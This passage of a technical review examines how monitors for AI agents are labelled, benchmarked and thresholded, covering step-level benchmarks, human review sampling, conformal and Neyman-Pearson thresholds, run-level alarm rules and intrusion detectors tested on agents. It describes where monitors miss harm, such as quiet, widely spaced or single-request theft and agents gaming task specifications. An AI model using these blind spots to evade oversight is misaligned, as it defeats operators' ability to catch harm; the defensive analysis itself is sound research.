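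In each StepGen group, the harmful run and its two safe versions have the same instructions, files and first steps. This keeps a monitor from learning to recognize the task instead of the harm, as a classifier can with inherited labels. Suppose the runs diverge at step 8. A monitor that relies only on the task and steps 1 to 7 must give the harmful and safe versions of step 8 the same score, so its AUROC within such pairs is 0.5. It can lower its training loss only by using what the agent does at step 8. The separate harmless run also discourages the monitor from treating the use of a particular tool as evidence of harm.

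Matched pairs also make a good test. *StepSafe* pairs 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task and counts a pair as correct if the monitor flags the unsafe run and passes the safe one. A monitor that recognises only the task gives both runs the same verdict and gets no pair right, while random guessing gets 25% right. Qwen3-4B, the small language model that StepSafe starts from, got 36.4% right and flagged both runs in 55.0% of pairs. Ordinary training on labelled examples raised the share of correct pairs to 70.9%. Adding the timing reward lowered it to 68.2%, because the monitor flagged more safe runs. Further training with the step annotations and with rules drawn from the monitor's false alarms raised it to 75.5%, though the monitor still flagged both runs in one pair out of six.

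Pairs can still contain misleading clues. In both of StepGen's safe continuations, the agent recognises the danger, so a monitor that reads the agent's text could learn to treat cautious wording as a sign of safety. It might then miss an agent that wrote similar words and went on to do harm. StepSafe's generated pairs are stricter because the two versions differ in a single permission, recipient, source of information or action.

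### Measuring when the alarm comes

A monitor can correctly flag a bad run but do so at the wrong time. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this. They collected 127 incident patterns from security databases, reports of AI failures and their own work with deployed agents. Language models then wrote 9,429 runs of coding agents, each 3 to 20 steps long. For each bad run, the prompt specified the violation and the step where it should occur. Each bad run has a clean counterpart with the same task.

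The model may not have followed the prompt exactly, so a second language model tried to find the harmful step without help. Four of the paper's authors then read every run on which it disagreed with the intended label, plus 20% of the others. Kappa for the position of the harmful step was 0.82. The shared beginnings match less closely than StepGen's, because the model wrote each run separately and was told from the start whether to include a harmful step.

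The benchmark's main measure is the early intervention rate. Among the bad runs that raise an alarm, it is the share in which the first alarm comes at the harmful step or within the next three steps. An alarm before the harmful step earns no credit. Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 bad and 108 clean runs based on incident patterns they had not used in development. Multiplying the detection rate by the early intervention rate gives the share of all bad runs that a monitor catches early:

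| Monitor | Detection rate | Early intervention rate | Bad runs caught early | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 0.89 | 85% | 5.6% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 0.23 | 20% | 77.8% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 0.08 | 2% | 25.0% |
| Text patterns, with the language model for unclear steps | 75.9% | 0.40 | 30% | 44.4% |

The text patterns have a respectable detection rate, but their first alarm comes on average five steps before the harm. Alarms at random steps would give an early intervention rate of 0.24, so the timing of these alarms carries no information. Accuracy showed this gap between the monitors in this test, at 0.54 for the text patterns and 0.95 for the language model, although Felicia and colleagues say that it cannot. A monitor that raises alarms on most clean runs will also raise them on the clean beginnings of bad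 runs.

Three security engineers, reading 100 bad runs step by step, reached an early intervention rate of 0.92. The language model reached 0.89, but it did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs, with a detection rate of 62%, an early intervention rate of 0.59 and a false alarm rate of 36.4%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs in this set came from the same templates they had used to develop the text patterns, which made these runs artificially hard for the language model. It is not obvious why they would be hard for a model that was not trained on those templates, or why the model also detected a smaller share of the bad runs. If 8.1% of runs are bad, as in the benchmark's full test set, the model's precision is 60% with the rates from the small set and 13% with those from the large one.

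The language model's early intervention rate on the larger set also fell with run length, from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. Real agents often take far more than 20 steps. The three-step allowance is also generous for harm that takes a single request. Shortening it to one step lowers the rate on the larger set from 0.59 to 0.34.

*DreamGuard* counts an intervention before the first hazardous step as a success, although it would not count under StepShield's measure. DreamGuard's monitor intervened this early in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. StepSafe's signal offers a way to decide between the two measures, because an early alarm is a useful warning if it comes after the signal and a guess if it comes before. DreamGuard's early alarms on SafetyDrift are probably more than guesses, since its monitor flagged only 3.7% of the safe runs.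 However, every false alarm rate reported for that benchmark is a multiple of 1/27, so the 3.7% may be a single false alarm in 27 safe runs.

### The case for labelling whole runs

*BraveGuard* labels whole runs because a step's safety can depend on the others. This is a good reason not to judge a step in isolation, but a step's label can take the earlier steps into account. StepSafe, StepGuard and DreamGuard all give the monitor the run's history. In one of StepShield's experiments, the language model's early intervention rate was highest, at 0.59, when it saw the current step and the five before it, compared with 0.55 when it saw all the preceding steps and 0.52 when it saw only the current one.

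A step is harder to label when its harm depends on later steps, as with the empty script that an agent may or may not fill with malicious code. StepSafe sensibly defines the signal using only what is visible at the time. Whole-run labels are still more accurate for harm like the split authentication token, where every step can look acceptable.

BraveGuard's results are less impressive than they first appear, partly because most of the test runs were unsafe. Three monitors trained on its labelled runs averaged 82.4% accuracy on AgentHazard, a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, when GPT-5.5 was the agent. Seven existing monitors averaged 38.8%. The published figures imply that 74% of these runs were unsafe, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been 74% accurate. They also imply that BraveGuard's monitors raised false alarms on 38% to 47% of the safe runs. When Gemini 3.1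 Pro was the agent, about 93% of the runs were unsafe, so flagging every run would have been more accurate than the trained monitors, which averaged 89.7%. AgentHazard also scores whole runs, so it can't show whether the monitors learned which steps were harmful.

### Whether the training carries over to other harm

Accurate step labels help only if the monitor also recognises harm that its developer didn't think to generate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoMonitor-Bench* by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on some kinds of misbehaviour and evaluating it on others. After training on safety violations in code, the model missed no such violations, down from 59%, and had a false alarm rate of 3%. But it missed 86% of the code samples that exploited loopholes in the task instead of solving it (specification gaming). After training on all 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of specification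 gaming, up from 49% before fine-tuning. When trained on answers that gave in to a user's suggestion, it missed little misbehaviour of any kind but had false alarm rates of 64% to 93%.

These results may not apply fully to agents because the samples are answers, code and written reasoning, with no records of tool use. Yang and colleagues paired good and bad responses in the test data but not consistently in the training data, so the model may have learned the style of each category. Training on the full set also lowered false alarms overall, so some of the extra misses may come from a stricter cut-off.

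Monitors built for agents generalize better, though unevenly. On benchmarks it was not trained on, StepGuard was 19 percentage points more accurate than the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct on R-Judge, but less than two points more accurate on TS-Bench-Harm. It gained 14 points on ATBench, but Zheng and colleagues had followed ATBench in choosing StepGen's tools and types of risk. In a comparison by StepSafe, a competitor, StepGuard failed to intervene in time in 32.7% of unsafe runs and flagged 21.5% of safe ones. DreamGuard was trained only on SafetyDrift. With the same thresholds, its false alarm rate rose from 3.7% on SafetyDrift to between 9.8% and 29.4% on the other three benchmarks.

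Real harm is probably harder to detect than any of these tests suggest. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that their runs are cleaner than production logs, and their generator had to give a short reason for every action, including the harmful one. The quality checks also make the harm easier to spot. StepGen rejects any plan that doesn't have exactly one unsafe action, and StepShield regenerates runs that fail review. These checks make the remaining labels more reliable but remove cases in which the harm has no clear location. A developer with even a handful of real incidents can check for this problem by comparing the monitor's scores on real and synthetic incidents. If the real incidents score much lower, the synthetic harm was too easy to detect.

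### Choosing windows for human review

People still have to read some real windows, and a developer can choose them in three ways. The first is to pick the windows the monitor scores highest. Reading these finds the most harm per hour and corrects the monitor's false alarms. But it mostly finds kinds of harm the monitor already detects, so a monitor retrained only on these windows will keep missing the others.

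Labeling windows with uncertain scores, such as those near the cut-off or where two monitors disagree, usually improves the monitor more per label, because a label it could already predict changes it little. When harm is rare, though, many of these windows will contain unusual but legitimate work.

Harm that the monitor confidently scores as benign appears in neither group. Only a random sample that includes low-scoring windows can reveal it. Suppose reviewers can read 2,000 of the 100,000 windows in the worked example. They read all of the 1,000 highest-scoring windows, a random 500 of the next 9,000, whose scores are uncertain, and a random 500 of the remaining 90,000. Each harmful window they find stands for as many windows as the sampling rate implies:

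| Group | Windows | Read | Harmful windows found | Each stands for | Estimated harmful windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 1,000 | 280 | 1 | 280 |
| Uncertain scores | 9,000 | 500 | 3 | 18 | 54 |
| Low scores | 90,000 | 500 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 284 | | 514 |

If the monitor raises an alarm only on the highest-scoring group, its estimated detection rate is 280/514, or 54%. This estimate depends heavily on the one harmful window found in the random sample of low-scoring windows. Had the sample contained none, the estimate would be 84%, and had it contained two, 40%. The sample shows that the low-scoring group contains harmful windows but gives only a rough estimate of how many. Even finding none in 500 windows would be compatible with a harm rate as high as about 0.6%, or 540 harmful windows in that group.

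The same weighting can estimate how many errors remain in a synthetic dataset. Each wrong label in StepShield's 20% sample would suggest about four more among the runs nobody read. Felicia and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels they found.

Spreading the random sample over many runs also helps. In the worked example, 500 windows from 500 different runs would cover about 50 bad runs, whereas five complete runs, which also contain 500 windows, have a 59% chance of including no bad run. When reviewers find a harmful window, they should read the rest of that run, which contains four more harmful windows. These are useful for training but should not count in the estimate, because the reviewers did not find them at random. Each sampled window also takes longer to judge than its length suggests, since the reviewer has to read the steps that led up to it.

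The developer should keep part of the random sample out of training and use it to test the next version of the monitor. As in the audits described earlier, reviewers should not see the monitor's scores.

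## Turning window scores into alarms

Better labels improve a monitor's scores, but to turn those scores into alarms, the developer still needs a threshold for single windows and a rule for combining the scores of the windows in a run. Unnoticed harm can make the threshold wrong even if the monitor ranks every window correctly.

### A threshold set on windows believed benign

Developers usually set the alarm threshold based on the false alarm rate that the operator can tolerate. They score a reference set of windows believed to be benign and choose the threshold so that only that share of the windows scores above it. If the operator can tolerate a rate of 0.1%, about 100 of 100,000 reference windows may score above the threshold.

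In the worked example, reviewers labelled 99,700 windows benign, but 200 of them are harmful. A monitor that ranks perfectly gives those 200 the highest scores in this reference set, so a threshold that leaves 100 windows above it falls in the middle of the harmful ones. If the missed harmful windows score like the other harmful ones, only about half of the 500 harmful windows raise an alarm. The operator sees few alarms because the true false alarm rate is zero. The measured AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is 0.999 on these labels.

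For a perfect ranking, the detection rate is the allowed false alarm rate divided by the contamination, capped at 100%. Tightening the allowed rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would therefore cut detection from 50% to 5%. A developer without labels who uses all 100,000 windows as the reference set would detect 20% of the harm at an allowed rate of 0.1%.

Inherited labels work better for setting the alarm threshold than for training. The 90,000 harmless windows from good runs give the right threshold if ordinary work scores about the same in good and bad runs.

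Reviewers who miss mainly quiet harm also distort the threshold less than reviewers who miss harm at random. If the monitor scores the 200 missed windows like ordinary work, they hardly affect the highest scores in the reference set. The monitor then still catches the 300 conspicuous windows, as many as it would with a clean reference set.

### Conformal p-values and 50 annotations

A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number for each window. If *n* is the size of the reference set, then

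*p* = (1 + number of reference windows that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1),

and the monitor raises an alarm when *p* is at most the allowed rate α. The reference windows must be separate from the training data. If they and a new benign window are independent draws from the same distribution, the new window is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it raises a false alarm with probability at most α. This holds for any scoring method, good or bad. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so an allowed rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 reference windows.

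Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what happens when the reference set contains harm. With *n*₀ benign and *n*₁ harmful reference windows, they prove that

false alarm rate ≤ α − (*n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − G),

where G is the average share of the harmful reference windows that score at or below the threshold. Contamination lowers this limit whenever G is less than 1 − α, which is true of any monitor that tends to score harm above ordinary work. For the perfect ranking in the worked example, G is about one half and the limit drops from 0.1% to about 0.002%.

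If a monitor scored all the hidden harm below the threshold, G would be 1 and the limit would rise above α, but with 200 harmful windows among 99,700, it would rise only from 0.1% to 0.1002%. At such low contamination, missed detections are a much greater concern for an operator than extra false alarms from hidden harm.

Trimming the highest-scoring reference windows also removes benign ones, which leaves the threshold too low. Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, in which a person labels just the *m* highest-scoring reference windows and removes only the harmful ones.

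They tested this on three tabular and six image datasets, with 100 random splits of each, and contaminated the training set as heavily as the reference set. The table shows averages over the image datasets for an allowed false alarm rate of 1%. Each cell gives the detection rate as a multiple of the rate with an untreated reference set, followed by the actual false alarm rate.

| Treatment of the reference set | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
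|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00; 0.8% | 1.00; 0.5% | 1.00; 0.4% |
| Remove every outlier (impossible in practice) | 1.17; 1.0% | 1.55; 1.0% | 1.96; 0.9% |
| Remove the highest scores unread | 1.66; 1.7% | 2.79; 2.7% | 4.16; 3.6% |
| Label the 50 highest scores, remove the outliers | 1.17; 1.0% | 1.52; 1.0% | 1.79; 0.8% |
| Label 50 random items, keep only the normal ones | 0; 0% | 0; 0% | 0; 0% |

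Fifty labels recovered all of the detection lost to 1% contamination and most of that lost to 5%. The method in the last row never raised an alarm because, with 50 reference items, *p* cannot fall below 1/51, or about 2%. Contamination reduces detection less when the operator tolerates more false alarms. At an allowed false alarm rate of about 3%, removing every outlier improved detection by only 6% to 45%. These figures are ratios, so even a near-doubling doesn't show that detection was good.

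With the perfect ranking in the worked example, the 50 highest-scoring reference windows are all harmful. Removing them moves the threshold from about the 100th to about the 150th of the 200 hidden windows, which raises the detection rate from about 50% to 75%. The proof for Label-Trim requires *m* to be at most α(*n* + 1). Here that allows 99 labels, which would raise detection to about 98%. On one of the tables, Bashari and colleagues found that false alarms stayed within the limit even with more labels than the proof allows.

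A less accurate monitor would gain less, because fewer of its 50 highest-scoring windows would be harmful. A contaminated training set has the same effect. As in an audit, the annotators need to see more than the first reviewers did.

For agents, the assumption of independent draws is harder to satisfy than the assumption about scores, because windows from one run resemble each other, and a new kind of task or an upgraded model changes what ordinary work looks like. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average false alarm rate over all benign windows. A monitor could have a false alarm rate of 0.01% on code editing and 2% on database maintenance and still average 0.1%.

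### Neyman-Pearson thresholds adjusted for wrong labels

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over the reference sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can yield a threshold that is too low. Neyman-Pearson classification limits one kind of error and minimizes the other within that limit. A standard algorithm for it picks a threshold high enough that the false alarm rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. This takes more data, at least 2,995 reference windows for α = 0.1% and δ = 5%.

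Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, show that this algorithm becomes far too cautious if it ignores wrong labels, and they derive a correction. Let *a* and *b* again be the shares of "harmful" and "benign" labels that are false, and D and F the shares of the two label groups that raise an alarm. The measured false alarm rate then exceeds the true one by

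*b*(D − F) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

This is another form of the earlier conversion by Jain and colleagues. The new step is to use it while choosing the threshold, with a safety margin to allow for chance.

For the reviewers' labels, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.2%. At the uncorrected threshold, F is 0.1% and D is 50%, so the correction is 0.1% and the estimated true rate is zero. The algorithm can therefore lower the threshold until F reaches about 0.3%. All the harmful windows then raise an alarm, along with 0.1% of the benign ones, which is the rate the operator asked for.

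This works only if missed harm scores like known harm. If the 200 missed windows score like ordinary work, the correction subtracts 0.2% for harmful windows that are not among the alarms. It lowers the threshold just as far, and now almost all of the alarms on windows labelled benign are false. Leaving out the safety margins, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Threshold | Missed harm scores like known harm: detection; false alarms | Missed harm scores like ordinary work: detection; false alarms |
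|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 50%; 0% | 60%; 0.1% |
| After labelling the 50 highest-scoring reference windows | 75%; 0% | 60%; 0.1% |
| Corrected with *b* = 0.2% | 100%; 0.1% | 60%; 0.3% |

For agents, labelling the highest-scoring windows seems safer than applying the correction, because the developer checks whether those windows are harmful instead of assuming it. The correction requires no reading, but it can triple the false alarms, and nothing in the data would show the increase.

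The correction also needs *a* and *b*, and overestimating them is much worse than underestimating them. If the developer takes *b* to be 0.4% in the worked example, the true false alarm rate rises to about 0.3% even when missed harm scores like known harm. Yao, Rava and colleagues therefore ask experts for figures that are certainly too low. In one of their simulations, *a* and *b* were both 5%, and the false alarm rate was supposed to exceed its limit in at most 10% of repetitions. With the correct figures, it did so in 8% to 11% of them. When they set both figures to 7%, it exceeded the limit in 14% of repetitions with 200 items per label group and 46% with 2,000, because the safety margin shrank with more data while the error in *a* and *b* stayed the same. With both set to 3%, that share fell from 6% to 0.5%, and the classifier still missed fewer positives than the uncorrected one.

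An estimate of *b* that is right on average will still be too high about half the time, so an audit should supply the lower end of its range for *b* rather than the middle. On 4,601 emails with artificially corrupted labels, the correction reduced the share of spam that four kinds of classifier missed from 15–31% to 12–23%, and false alarms stayed within their limit about as often as intended.

The correction is pointless if the error rates supplied to it are very low, as *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* points out. The paper's method instead estimates the error rates from the labelled data. In general this is impossible, because different combinations of error rates and class distributions can produce identical data. The method makes it possible by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' densities is a linear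 function of chosen features. It also assumes that labelling errors don't depend on what is in a window, so it doesn't help with reviewers who overlook inconspicuous harm.

### From windows to a verdict on a run

An operator usually has to decide about a run, for instance whether to stop it or have someone read it. Suppose the monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 50% per window. The simplest rule flags a run as soon as one window raises an alarm, which is the run-time counterpart of maximum pooling in training. A clean run of 100 windows then has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% chance of being flagged, and a bad run with five harmful windows escapes only if the monitor misses all five, with probability 0.5⁵ = 3%. Requiring more alarms changes the balance:

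| Alarms required | Bad runs caught, of 100 | Clean runs flagged, of 900 | Share of flagged runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 86 | 53% |
| 2 | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| 3 | 50 | 0.1 | over 99% |

The count of bad runs is based only on alarms on harmful windows. If the rule requires two alarms, a stray false alarm would make one or two more bad runs meet the threshold.

Requiring two alarms looks like the best compromise here, but this rule is more likely to flag a clean run the longer the run is. In a clean run of 1,000 windows, the chance of at least two false alarms is 26%. Requiring the two alarms to fall within five consecutive windows avoids most of these false flags. For runs of 100 windows, it would reduce the number of clean runs flagged from four to fewer than one, without losing any detections if the five harmful windows are consecutive.

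All of these figures assume that the monitor's errors are independent from window to window, which they seldom are. If the five harmful windows belong to a single theft, the monitor may well flag either all of them or none, in which case it catches 50 of the 100 bad runs whether the rule requires one alarm or five.

False alarms cluster by task. An agent assigned to replace old passwords will open credential files all day, and a monitor that wrongly flags this once will flag it every time. The 900 clean runs produce 90 false alarms. If these come in groups of ten, each within a single run, the one-alarm rule flags nine clean runs instead of 86. The two-alarm rule also flags nine, more than twice the number in the table, and requiring the alarms to be close together may not help.

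A developer can avoid assuming that windows are independent by setting the threshold on whole runs. Each reference run gets one score, such as its second-highest window score, and a conformal p-value compares a new run's score with the reference scores. The windows within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent.

The drawback is a much smaller and often more contaminated reference set. If reviewers overlook 40 of the 100 bad runs, 4.3% of the 940 runs they consider good are actually bad, compared with about 0.2% contamination for windows. At an allowed false alarm rate of 1%, even a monitor that ranked runs perfectly would catch fewer than a quarter of the bad ones. The proof for Label-Trim covers only nine annotations here, so a cautious developer would read many more runs and check the resulting threshold on separate clean runs.

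### Lasting changes and scattered weak signals

Counting alarms ignores how far each score is from the threshold. A cumulative sum keeps more of this information. For each new window with score *xₜ*, the monitor updates a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + *xₜ* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* lies between the average score of ordinary work and that of harm. Suppose ordinary windows average 0, harmful ones average 2, and *k* is 1. A harmful window then adds 1 to the total on average, and an ordinary one subtracts 1 until the total reaches zero.

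With a limit of 4, five harmful windows in a row bring the total to about 5 and raise an alarm. If 20 ordinary windows separate each harmful one from the next, the total rises to about 1 and falls back to zero each time, so it never reaches the limit. Cumulative sums are therefore good at detecting lasting changes in behavior, such as when an agent reads a malicious instruction and follows it for the rest of the run. They are poor at detecting an agent that does harm in short, widely spaced bursts.

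Adding up all the scores without an allowance would keep the evidence but also all the noise. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the sum over 100 independent windows has a standard deviation of 10. The five harmful windows raise the sum by only 10, so many clean runs would score as high.

Higher criticism is a test for a few weak signals at unknown positions. It sorts the *n* p-values of a run from smallest to largest and computes

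HC = max over *i* of √*n* (*i*/*n* − *p*₍ᵢ₎) / √(*p*₍ᵢ₎(1 − *p*₍ᵢ₎)),

where *p*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest. This measures whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce. In a clean run of 100 windows, about one should have a p-value of 1% or less. If five do, the excess is four standard deviations, although none of the five might be striking alone. The maximum picks the level at which the excess stands out most, so nobody has to know beforehand how many harmful windows to expect or how strong their signal is.

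*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* proves that this test works wherever any test can, in the limit of very many independent windows. For normally distributed scores, the result assumes that *n*^(1 − β) of the *n* windows are harmful and that harm raises a score by √(2*r* ln *n*) standard deviations. When β is between ½ and ¾, detection becomes reliable as *n* grows if *r* exceeds β − ½, and impossible if *r* is smaller. Five harmful windows in 100 give β = 0.65 and a threshold of *r* = 0.15, which is a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the result to a broad class of other score distributions.

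The theory assumes a very large number of windows, so in a run of 100, a shift of 1.2 standard deviations would probably not be enough in practice. Higher criticism also has only a small advantage over simpler rules at this size. Its limit is 1.18 standard deviations, compared with about 1.24 for judging a run by its single smallest p-value. It gains more in long runs with many faint signals. For 20 harmful windows in 1,000, its limit is about 0.96, compared with about 1.27 for the smallest p-value.

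If scores are normally distributed, a monitor that catches half the harmful windows at a false alarm rate of 0.1% has a shift of 3.1 standard deviations, which is large enough that its operator can just count alarms. Higher criticism is more relevant to weak monitors, but it too assumes independent windows, and it cannot distinguish five unusual steps in a legitimate password-replacement job from five harmful ones. It also flags only the run as a whole, so someone still has to find the harmful steps.

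### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how strict the false alarm rate has to be. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million. By Bayes' theorem, precision is

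πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. If the detection rate falls to 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection. The term for false alarms dominates because nearly everything is benign.

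Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. He relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also estimated the base rate and the number of records per intrusion, but his argument holds even if either estimate changes substantially.

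In the worked example, a monitor with a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% raises 250 true and about 100 false alarms, a precision of 72%. The same monitor would be useless in everyday work if one run in 20,000 were bad. Among 2 million windows, it would raise two or three true alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Combining windows helps but doesn't solve the problem:

| Rule, for 20,000 runs with one bad run | Chance of catching the bad run | Clean runs flagged | Precision |
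|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 97% | 1,900 | 0.05% |
| Two alarms | 81% | 93 | 0.9% |
| Three alarms | 50% | 3 | 14% |

These are again figures for independent errors, and clustering by task would spoil the last two rows most.

An operator can respond to a flagged run without treating the flag as proof of misbehaviour. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is expensive, and to ignoring signals, which makes the detector pointless. Waiting works better against an intruder who keeps producing signals than against an agent that can send out a password file in one request.

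### A cheap filter followed by a language model

A more common answer is to pass flagged runs to a slower, more accurate judge. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a service for companies that run agents on Google's cloud, works this way. It was in private preview in September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan all traffic for unusual sessions, and a language model then examines only those sessions. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a further layer that looks at individual tool calls and their parameters.

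Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that can list a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool until it has copied the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. Telling theft from a stocktake requires context that a count of tool calls leaves out but a language model can read.

In principle, putting a filter before the language model greatly reduces both false alarms and the number of runs the model reads. Suppose the filter passes on 80% of bad runs and 1% of clean ones, and the language model flags 90% of the bad runs and 1% of the clean runs that it reads. With one bad run in 20,000, the model reads about 200 runs instead of 20,000. It raises about two false alarms and has a 72% chance of catching the bad run, so precision is 26%. The language model alone would raise about 200 false alarms,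 for a precision of 0.4%.

This calculation uses the same false alarm rate for the model on filtered runs as on all runs. The rate is probably higher on filtered runs, because the filter selects the strangest legitimate work. At 10%, there would be 20 false alarms and precision would fall to 3.5%. A developer should therefore measure the second stage on runs that the filter has flagged, since its accuracy on ordinary runs is weak evidence of its accuracy on flagged ones.

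The language model never sees the runs that the filter drops. In this example, the filter drops 20% of bad runs, so even a perfect language model could not raise overall detection above 80%. A filter that looks for statistical outliers will tend to miss a theft that takes one normal-looking request, or a harmful habit so frequent that it has become part of the baseline. The combined monitor that Felicia and colleagues tested likewise caught fewer bad runs than the language model alone.

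Google does not depend entirely on this filter. Its separate Agent Threat Detection checks for known malicious activity, such as connections to addresses with a bad record, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports. This helps with familiar attacks but not with an agent that misuses a tool it is allowed to use. The anomaly service analyses sessions outside the agent's live workflow, which avoids slowing the agent down, but an alarm may arrive after the harm is done.

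Google Cloud gives no detection or false alarm rates for any of the layers. Each finding has a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. An operator would need to check the scores against sessions from the same agents that have already been judged for harm before reading 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm. An anomaly need not be harmful, and a score that is accurate where harm is common can be far too high where harm is rare.

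Measuring how many bad runs the filter misses is even harder. At the rates above, it misses one per 100,000 runs. If the language model also read a random 1% of the runs the filter had cleared, that sample would include a missed bad run about once per 10 million runs. Most operators would have to estimate the miss rate by staging incidents, including subtle ones, and counting how many the filter passes to the language model.

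## Intrusion detection methods tested on AI agents

Many companies already run intrusion detectors on the computers where their agents work. These detectors use much of the same telemetry as an agent monitor, and most need no labelled examples of harm, so they seem like an easy way to avoid the labelling problem. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested these detectors, or new methods based on the same ideas, on AI agents.

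### Four families of detector

The simplest detectors look for specific events. Falco compares system calls with written rules, such as "raise an alarm if this account changes a file in that folder". AIDE (Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment), a file integrity checker, records the size, permissions and a cryptographic fingerprint of each protected file and later reports any file that no longer matches. Neither tool learns from data, so wrong labels cannot affect it.

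A second family of methods models the order of system calls. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues proposed that short sequences of calls could serve as a signature of a program's normal behaviour. This idea led to STIDE (sequence time-delay embedding), which stores every sequence of, for example, six consecutive calls in a record of normal activity, then flags any later sequence that is not in its store. With 50 kinds of call, about 15.6 billion six-call sequences are possible, but a given program normally produces very few of them. A single out-of-place call appears in up to six overlapping sequences, so STIDE has up to six chances to flag it.

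Other detectors compare provenance graphs of processes, files and connections. UNICORN, for example, learns what graphs of normal activity look like and flags graphs that differ too much from these.

Statistical baseline methods profile each user or program. Suppose an employee uploads 200 megabytes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the alarm limit is 2 standard deviations above the average, a day with 320 megabytes raises an alarm because it is (320 − 200)/50 = 2.4 standard deviations above.

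All of these methods assume that normal behaviour is stable. A baseline works only if next week's activity resembles last week's, and a fixed rule works only if legitimate programs rarely do what it forbids. A mail server fits this assumption well, but an agent may write and run a program that has never existed before, and it may take different steps each time it gets the same request. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) reworded users' requests without changing the goal and found that agents looked up different information along the way.

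### Tests on a self-hosted agent

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested all four families on one set of recordings. Their agent ran on Linux and kept its memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files. The attacks tampered with those files, which is hard to recognise because the agent also updates some of the same files during legitimate work.

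The recordings combined five sources of telemetry: two Linux services that report file events (inotify and fanotify), the system's audit log, an eBPF recorder and the system-call recorder Sysdig. No single source supplied everything the detectors needed. Each detector read only the part of the recordings it was designed for. Chen and colleagues accepted a run only if they could trace at least 95% of the file references to a path and no source had dropped events.

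The trainable detectors learned from 176 clean runs covering coding, research, system operations and general office work. The test used 60 other clean runs and 55 attack runs. In 35 of the attack runs, the agent wrote the malicious content after reading manipulated input. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the harmful file operation directly under the agent's account. The totals in the table differ between methods because the statistical methods need a write of known size, which only 23 of the attacks provided, and UNICORN could not process every graph.

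| Monitor | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean runs that updated the agent's own files | False alarms on other clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 52 of 55 | 32 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Falco | 43 of 55 | 21 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| STIDE | 55 of 55 | 32 of 32 | 26 of 28 |
| UNICORN | 35 of 41 | 27 of 27 | 8 of 20 |
| Size and timing of writes, one baseline for all work | 19 of 23 | 10 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
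| Size and timing of writes, one baseline per kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Decision tree trained on clean runs and attacks | 15 of 23 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 28 |

AIDE flagged every clean run in which the agent updated its own files, and it flagged no other clean runs. It reliably detects changes but cannot distinguish harmful changes from legitimate ones. Its overall false alarm rate of 53% therefore depends on how often the test tasks called for an update. Only 15% of the coding runs among the 236 clean runs changed such a file, so AIDE would raise far fewer false alarms on a coding agent.

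STIDE caught every attack but also flagged 58 of the 60 clean runs. It raised an alarm if a process contained even one unfamiliar sequence, which makes it as sensitive to stray events as the rule that labels a window harmful if it contains any harmful event. Requiring more unfamiliar sequences might have reduced the false alarms, but Chen and colleagues fixed the rule in advance and did not report results for other limits.

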